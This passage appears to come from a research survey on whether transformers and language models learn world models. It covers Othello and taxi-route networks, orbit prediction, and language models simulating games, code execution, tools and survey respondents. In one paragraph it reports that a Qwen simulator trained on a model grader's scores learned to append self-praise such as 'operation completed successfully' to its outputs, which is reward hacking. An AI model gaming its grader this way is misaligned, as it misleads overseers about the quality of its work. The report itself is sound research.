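| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The numbers are the share of trips with a valid route. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns puts a detour in roughly a third of trips. The share of invalid routes rose by nearly that much, so a single detour usually made the route invalid.

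The training data explains part of this failure. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would have low distinction recall, because it would give almost no probability to a legal turn that no shortest route takes. Its training also wouldn't show it what to do after a detour. The compression result is harder to explain this way. The shortest way from a corner to a destination is the same however the taxi got there, so a perfect predictor should nearly always pass the compression test, but this network scored 0.10.

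The compression test is also very strict. A pair of histories fails if even one continuation gets a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other. That may be why the network trained on random routes scored only 0.50 but handled detours well. Its training data covered far more of the map and was much larger (4.7 billion tokens, against 120 million for the shortest routes).

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced random moves. The championship version, trained on expert games, did badly on both tests and failed as soon as a forced move replaced its own choice. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules.

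### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network might have a consistent state but still be unable to apply it to a new problem. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

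They then gave the network some further training to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor, although a network that had already learned to compute these quantities should need few examples. A program that searched for a formula to fit the predictions found a different nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × mass)). The same search recovered Newton's law in all five cases from a simple predictor that had the true masses and positions.

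Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict positions well without any concept of force. A network that continues each curve from its earlier points could do the same.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Next-move training seems to have taught it enough about the board to find legal moves, but not always where every disc was. That training still helped with other questions about the board. After the same further training, a transformer that had learned from Othello games could tell which player had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not. The network therefore had useful information about the board, even though it didn't generalise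 from small samples as if only the board mattered.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit failure to how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, so it had to learn their order. It learned the order only roughly, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal space. The network therefore lacked the accurate distances it needed to compute the gravitational force.

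Liu and colleagues fed small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With a long stretch of past positions to look at, the networks fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, they developed representations of Newton's forces. The reason is that over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

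With only two positions, a network can't fit an ellipse, so it has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force.

These experiments show that a transformer can learn the force from positions alone, but not that ordinary training would teach it to do so. The researchers chose the short window because they knew that Newton's law needs only the recent past. A developer who didn't know the law would have had no particular reason to discard the earlier positions, which help with prediction.

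### Behavioural tests on general language models

Othello-GPT, the taxi networks and the orbit network were each trained on a single kind of data. A general language model has been trained on physics textbooks, street directories and the rules of Othello, so the failures of these small networks don't tell us how it would do. Fewer studies have tested general language models directly.

Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about which of three people sits in which of three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far still allow. Two different lists of statements can leave the same arrangements open, and a consistent model should then accept the same further statements. These are the results for three pairs of related models:

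| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5, 110 billion | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The stronger model in each pair solved more puzzles but wasn't always more consistent. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, yet scored lower than GPT-3.5 on compression. Most scores have errors of about 0.04, so the only clear gains are in compression for the Qwen pair and in distinction for the other two pairs.

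All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models. Three people can sit in three seats in only six ways, so a model that writes out a chain of thought could list them all and rule out the impossible ones. It could then give consistent answers even if its activations held no consistent state, because the state would be in its text.

The orbit study also tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models from 2025. Vafa and colleagues gave each model 450 positions of a planet around its sun, along with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that the numbers were forces. The masses don't change within a solar system, so a model that recognised the inverse-square pattern could have calculated every missing value from a single known one. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted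 to them were simpler than those fitted to the small network's predictions but still wrong.

This experiment was small, with five solar systems per model. Unlike the small network tested earlier, all three models can state Newton's law when asked, but they didn't apply it here. Telling them that the numbers were forces would help show whether they failed to recognise the problem or failed to do the calculation.

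The evidence on whether newer and larger models do better is mixed. Probes read places and dates more accurately from larger Llama 2 models, but consistency scores on the seating puzzles don't rise steadily with size or ability. The orbit test can't show a trend because it compared three models of about the same age. Running the seating and orbit tests on several generations of models from one developer, with and without a chain of thought, would show whether consistency improves as the loss falls.

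## Running a language model as a simulator and scoring it

Consistency tests on small networks look for contradictions among a network's own predictions. Running a language model as a simulator tests whether its predictions match a reference environment, such as a game engine or a Python interpreter. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model the rules, the complete current state and an action.
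2. Ask it for the next state.
3. Carry out the same action in the reference environment and compare the results.
4. Repeat this from many true states to get the accuracy for single steps.
5. Start again from one state, feed each prediction back as the input for the next, and record how far the rollout drifts from the reference.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure single steps, using text games. In one game, an empty cup stands in a sink. If the player turns on the sink, the next state must show that the sink is on, the direct result of the action, and that the cup is full of water, which follows from how the game's world works.

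Steps where the state changes should be scored separately from steps where it stays the same. A program that only copies the previous state is right on every step where nothing changes, so its average over all steps can be high even though it never predicts a change.

States are harder to compare when they are written in ordinary prose. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because "there is a mug here" and "you see a mug" describe the same scene. *MemWM* (2026) warns that scores based on overlapping text can also mislead. "The safe is now locked" and "the safe is now unlocked" are almost the same string, but the difference may determine the outcome of the game.

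A second language model can also grade each prediction against the real result. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team told the grader to require an exact match for anything the action determines, such as the contents of a file, but to accept any plausible timestamp. When the team used these grades as rewards in training, the simulator began adding praise for itself, such as "operation completed successfully", to its predictions. The team countered this partly by adding automatic checks that praise couldn't influence.

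### How errors add up

If each step of a rollout is correct with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ, as in the 100-step proof described earlier.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps without an error | 100 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 0.6% | practically never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For half of all 100-step rollouts to be free of error, accuracy would have to be 99.3% per step.

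The first row uses GPT-4's best score from 2024 on steps that changed something. Wang and colleagues calculated the fall to below 1% after ten steps by multiplication, without running GPT-4 for ten steps, though the survey *World Models* lists the fall among their findings.

Multiplying per-step accuracies can underestimate how well a simulator does over many steps. Suppose a simulator has an average error rate of 1% per step, but all the errors come from one game in ten, where the rate is 10%. Then 90% of 100-step rollouts are free of error, instead of the 37% that multiplying gives. Some errors are also harmless. A wrong temperature for a stove that nobody uses won't stop the player from finishing the game.

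It can also be too optimistic. After one mistake, the model works from a state that may never occur in the real game, and this makes another mistake more likely. To find out where a long rollout goes wrong, a tester can correct one part of the input, such as the action, at every step and see whether the rollout still drifts from the real game.

### Text games

One way to limit drift is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) has a model predict a whole series of steps as one structured trajectory, reasoning only about the facts that change. This gave the best average accuracy over long stretches, with most of the advantage at the longer ones. The paper also tested whether the predictions responded to different actions. Only the new method showed a statistically significant response, while the others showed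 no effect or one in the wrong direction. Accuracy on recorded games therefore doesn't show that a simulator properly accounts for the player's actions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results in *From Word to World*. They tested general models with three examples in the prompt, and trained small models on tens of thousands of recorded games. To test long rollouts, they had agents play inside the simulator, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The last column of the table shows the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when playing directly in the real environment.

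| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, single steps | Trained 7B model, single steps | Trained 7B model, long rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

TextWorld's score is low for single steps but high for rollouts, partly because the exact-match test rejects correct states that are worded differently. The ratio can also hide errors. GPT-4o-mini won every TextWorld game inside the simulator, but only 69% of those games succeeded on replay, so the simulator counted some failed games as wins.

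In ALFWorld, agents' success rates in the trained simulators also stayed close to the real ones when the layouts and room types were new, but the rules of the game were the same. A harder test would change what an action does, for example by making the tap empty the cup. When Wang and colleagues removed the rules from the prompt in an earlier study, GPT-4's accuracy on steps where something changed fell only from 59.9% to 54.1%. GPT-4 apparently relied mostly on what it had already learned about sinks and stoves, which would lead to errors in a game with unusual rules.

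Simulators also do worse with unfamiliar players. Li and colleagues trained a SciWorld simulator only on games played by GPT-4o. Its rollout ratio was 0.49 when the player was GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model that makes moves GPT-4o rarely would. Training on the same number of games from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. The taxi networks also improved when their training routes included random wandering.

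GPT-4's results from 2024 are dated, but they show which changes were hardest to predict. It correctly predicted up to 77.1% of the direct effects of actions, but at most 49.7% of the changes the game world produced on its own. Many errors involved arithmetic or scientific knowledge. On games chosen because GPT-4 did badly at them, four of the paper's authors averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4. A system trained on the same benchmark still did worse on steps where something changed. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that one version got 33% of those steps right and 74% of the rest.

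For household and science games, the newer results support the rollouts claim over the length of a game, but only for models trained on many games from the same environment. They also support the change claim as far as the models' behaviour goes, but showing how a model represents the state would require examining its network.

### Program execution

A Python interpreter gives the exact value of every variable after every line, so it is an excellent reference for scoring a model's simulation of a program. Simulated execution also has practical uses. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict what a programmer would see after common debugger commands, such as stepping into a function. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains models to simulate their own programs and then choose among several attempted solutions.

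Both follow Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. For *CWM* (2025), Meta recorded the execution of more than 120 million Python functions and trained the model to predict each line that runs and the state of the variables just after it. On new functions from two collections, it predicted 96–97% of the states exactly. It predicted 88% of the final outputs in one collection and 94% in the other.

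These figures show that assuming errors are independent can be misleading. For the collection with 88% correct outputs, the average trace is 497 tokens long, or roughly 20 steps. If errors in the states were independent, only about 53% of traces would be free of them (0.969²⁰). The errors must therefore be concentrated in a few traces, or leave the final output correct, or both.

String operations fail in the opposite way. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, chose 15 string functions that Meta's model handled with 95.3% accuracy when each appeared alone. If errors were independent, the model would get five in a row right about 79% of the time, but it did so 25% of the time. It made no mistakes on 70 programs with five nested operations on numbers, lists and other kinds of data. Rahmani attributes the difference to tokenization, because the same characters can become different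 tokens when the text around them changes.

In a test of long rollouts, the model had to track five variables as a program repeatedly shuffled their values. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 steps, usually because it wrote down the wrong next command, which made every later state wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps, or about 99.9% per step, so the model was much better at updating the state than at copying the program.

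Models that do well on short programs still fail on harder ones. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) built a test from 1,050 traces in 14 programming languages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 5.6% of them exactly right. The test used the traces on which three other models did worst, so the score is a poor guide to performance on typical code. Answers could also run to hundreds of lines, and one wrong character made the whole answer wrong.

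Every new program combines familiar rules in a new way, but a misconception about programming amounts to a changed rule. For example, a beginner may think that after "b = a", changing a will also change b. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, asked 13 models to trace code as a student with a given misconception would. Frontier models did this reliably, while models specialised for code executed the program correctly instead. Specialised training may therefore improve accuracy under the usual rules but make a model less able to follow different ones.

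For short programs that don't depend heavily on strings, these results strongly support the change claim. They support the rollouts claim only when something keeps the simulator on the right line of the program. In both cases the model writes the state into its text at every step, so its activations don't have to hold the state for long.

### Websites and tool environments

Developers train AI agents by having them practise with tools such as databases, calendars and search engines. Real tools can be slow, costly or unsafe to use for this, so researchers have begun to replace them with language models. In 2025, *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* simulated software tools this way, and *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* simulated the screens of websites and apps.

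The Qwen team's simulator from June 2026 covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and web search. On the team's own benchmark, where the grader's scores run from 0 to 100, it averaged 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Every model did worst on web search, where the best score was 37.8, because a simulator has no access to what is on the web today. Some of the skill carried over between environments. Reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone raised the simulator's score on software engineering from 52.0 to 63.5 and on search from 20.2 to 32.0. But the benchmark gives the model the true history before each prediction, so it doesn't measure drift.

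A stricter test exposes larger failures. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven models the complete state of a system, a request to a tool and the tool's code. The models had to predict every change to the stored state. In the larger of the paper's two test sets, accuracy depended heavily on how many changes the request caused:

| Changes to the state | Predicted states that were entirely correct |
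|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |

On the main test set, the models got 10–23% right among requests that involved any change. Turning reasoning on raised the range only to 19–25%.

These scores understate how well the models simulate. When a tool marks a task as complete, it may also store the time from the computer's clock, to a fraction of a second. No simulator could predict that value from the state and the code, yet the test counts the whole state as wrong without it. A fairer score would leave out such values, as the Qwen team's grader does.

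Other errors can't be explained this way. In one case, a tool accepted three wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. A fourth rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. The tool's code contained neither rule. The models seem to have replaced the rules they were given with checks that similar software often makes, which suggests they may simulate environments with unusual rules poorly.

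An agent may not notice these mistakes. For four of the models, the tool's reply to the agent was still exactly right in 50–64% of the cases where a prediction with three or more changes was wrong. The agent would carry on with a corrupted database, and the error might not show up until many steps later.

An inaccurate simulator can still be good for training agents. The Qwen team trained agents in its simulator and tested them on real tools. Ordinary simulation raised the score on the MCPMark benchmark from 21.5% to 24.6%. When the simulator was instructed to cause particular difficulties, such as errors and incomplete results, the score rose to 33.8%. On another benchmark, Tool Decathlon, ordinary simulation lowered the score from 32.4% to 31.5%, while simulation with such instructions raised it to 36.1%.

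For web search, the team used fictional worlds, including one in which 430 people had moved to Mars by 2030. The simulator invented news articles and records to match. An agent trained in such worlds scored 50.3% on a test of real searches, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine. The simulated search results were designed to leave out part of each answer, so the agent got into the habit of opening and reading pages. These gains show that the simulator provided useful practice, but not that it predicted the real web accurately, because it was inventing a different one.

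Agents can also use a simulator to check a plan. In WebShop, where buying the wrong product ends the task, Li and colleagues let agents simulate a purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53%. Contact with the real environment also reduced drift in WebShop. Starting each rollout with real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

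For websites and tools, the sampling claim has good support, and the change claim has support mainly for actions with one or two effects. The rollouts claim does not yet hold for open-ended sites unless the simulation is repeatedly corrected with real data.

### People

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model further on people's choices in psychology experiments from a dataset called Psych-101, and called the result "a foundation model of human cognition". The main evidence for the model is how well its choices match those of the participants.

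Critics dispute what that match shows. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that two systems can give the same answers even if only one thinks as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism, and suggests that it would probably fit almost any data with statistical regularities. These objections count against using Centaur as evidence for the states claim or the change claim. They matter less for predicting how often people will choose each option, because that doesn't require the right mechanism.

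When simulating a survey, a model can match more individual answers than another model but reproduce the overall frequencies less accurately. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and nothing else is known about them. A model that always answers yes matches 60% of individuals. A model that answers yes 60% of the time matches only 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²), but it reproduces the 60/40 split. Scoring simulated respondents one by one would therefore favour the first model, even though its answers show no disagreement.

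Post-training can cause this loss of variety, as with the coin that nearly always lands heads. Anyone simulating a survey should compare the spread of answers with the real spread, both overall and within each group of respondents, for the base model and the post-trained model. A new question, or one about a policy that nobody had proposed when training ended, would test more than memory of published polls. A long interview would test whether rollouts stay consistent, since a simulated person who says they have no children shouldn't mention a daughter later.

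Yeltekin's example of student misconceptions shows a related limit. A model that can imitate a student with a given error may still be unable to estimate accurately how many students make that error, and a teacher planning a course would need it to do both.

### When the model writes the simulator

A language model can also write a program that simulates the environment, instead of making the predictions itself. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a model the rules of a game and a few records of random play. The model wrote the game in Python, and an automatic test checked the program against every recorded move and returned any errors for the model to fix. A standard search algorithm then used the program to look ahead and choose moves. This system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games.

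Code removes one source of drift, because a correct program is as accurate on step 1,000 as on step one. But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) added a tiebreak rule to a small war game. The rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A simulator without the rule agreed with every recorded move in the test and with at least 98% of the states that came up in planning. A player who relied on that simulator won 40.4% of games, compared with 49.5% for one who used the true rules.

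The expected harm from such a gap is

cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)^N,

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of random games in the test. The second factor is the probability that the test never encounters the rule. Here the cost is 9.1 percentage points. With 20 test games, the chance of missing the rule is 60% and the expected loss is 5.5 points. With 100 games, these fall to 8% and 0.7 points.

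Better test games can help more than additional random ones. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed to hide an error from random play, 2,000 random games failed to expose the error, but replacing one of them with a competent player's game exposed it. The language models correctly translated the rules they were given into code, but when they tried to repair their programs in these experiments, they never worked out the missing rule from examples.

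Whether code counts towards the simulator claim depends partly on what we mean by the simulator. If we mean the whole system, including its tools, then code should count. That system can run forward for as long as needed and still give accurate results, and it has the explicit record of the world that Marcus finds missing from language models.

The argument against counting programs written by a language model as evidence that it is a world simulator is that the original claim was about what prediction teaches a network. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the program as the world model and the language model as its author, so the dynamics are in the program rather than the network. A model that turns a game's rulebook into Python shows skill at translation, but its weights may have contained nothing about the game beforehand. Some systems use a language model for only part of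 the simulation. In *SWE-World* (2026), a real sandbox carries out an agent's changes to files, while a language model predicts what the edited program would print.

Much of this disagreement can be settled by reporting where the rules came from and what carried them out. The same environment can be run under four conditions, and success means something different in each:

| | The model predicts each state itself | The model writes and runs code |
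|---|---|---|
| **Rules in the prompt** | It can apply rules that it reads. | It can translate rules into a program. |
| **No rules in the prompt** | It knows how the environment works and can apply that knowledge. | It knows the rules well enough to write them down. |

The bottom row is the one relevant to what the model learned in training, provided the prompt contains no examples from which it could infer the rules. Even there, success with code alone doesn't show that a model can apply the rules itself, since the reasoning models in the orbit test could state Newton's law but didn't apply it to the numbers. Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the ten games they used, so the model must have got the rules of those four from the prompt and the recorded play.
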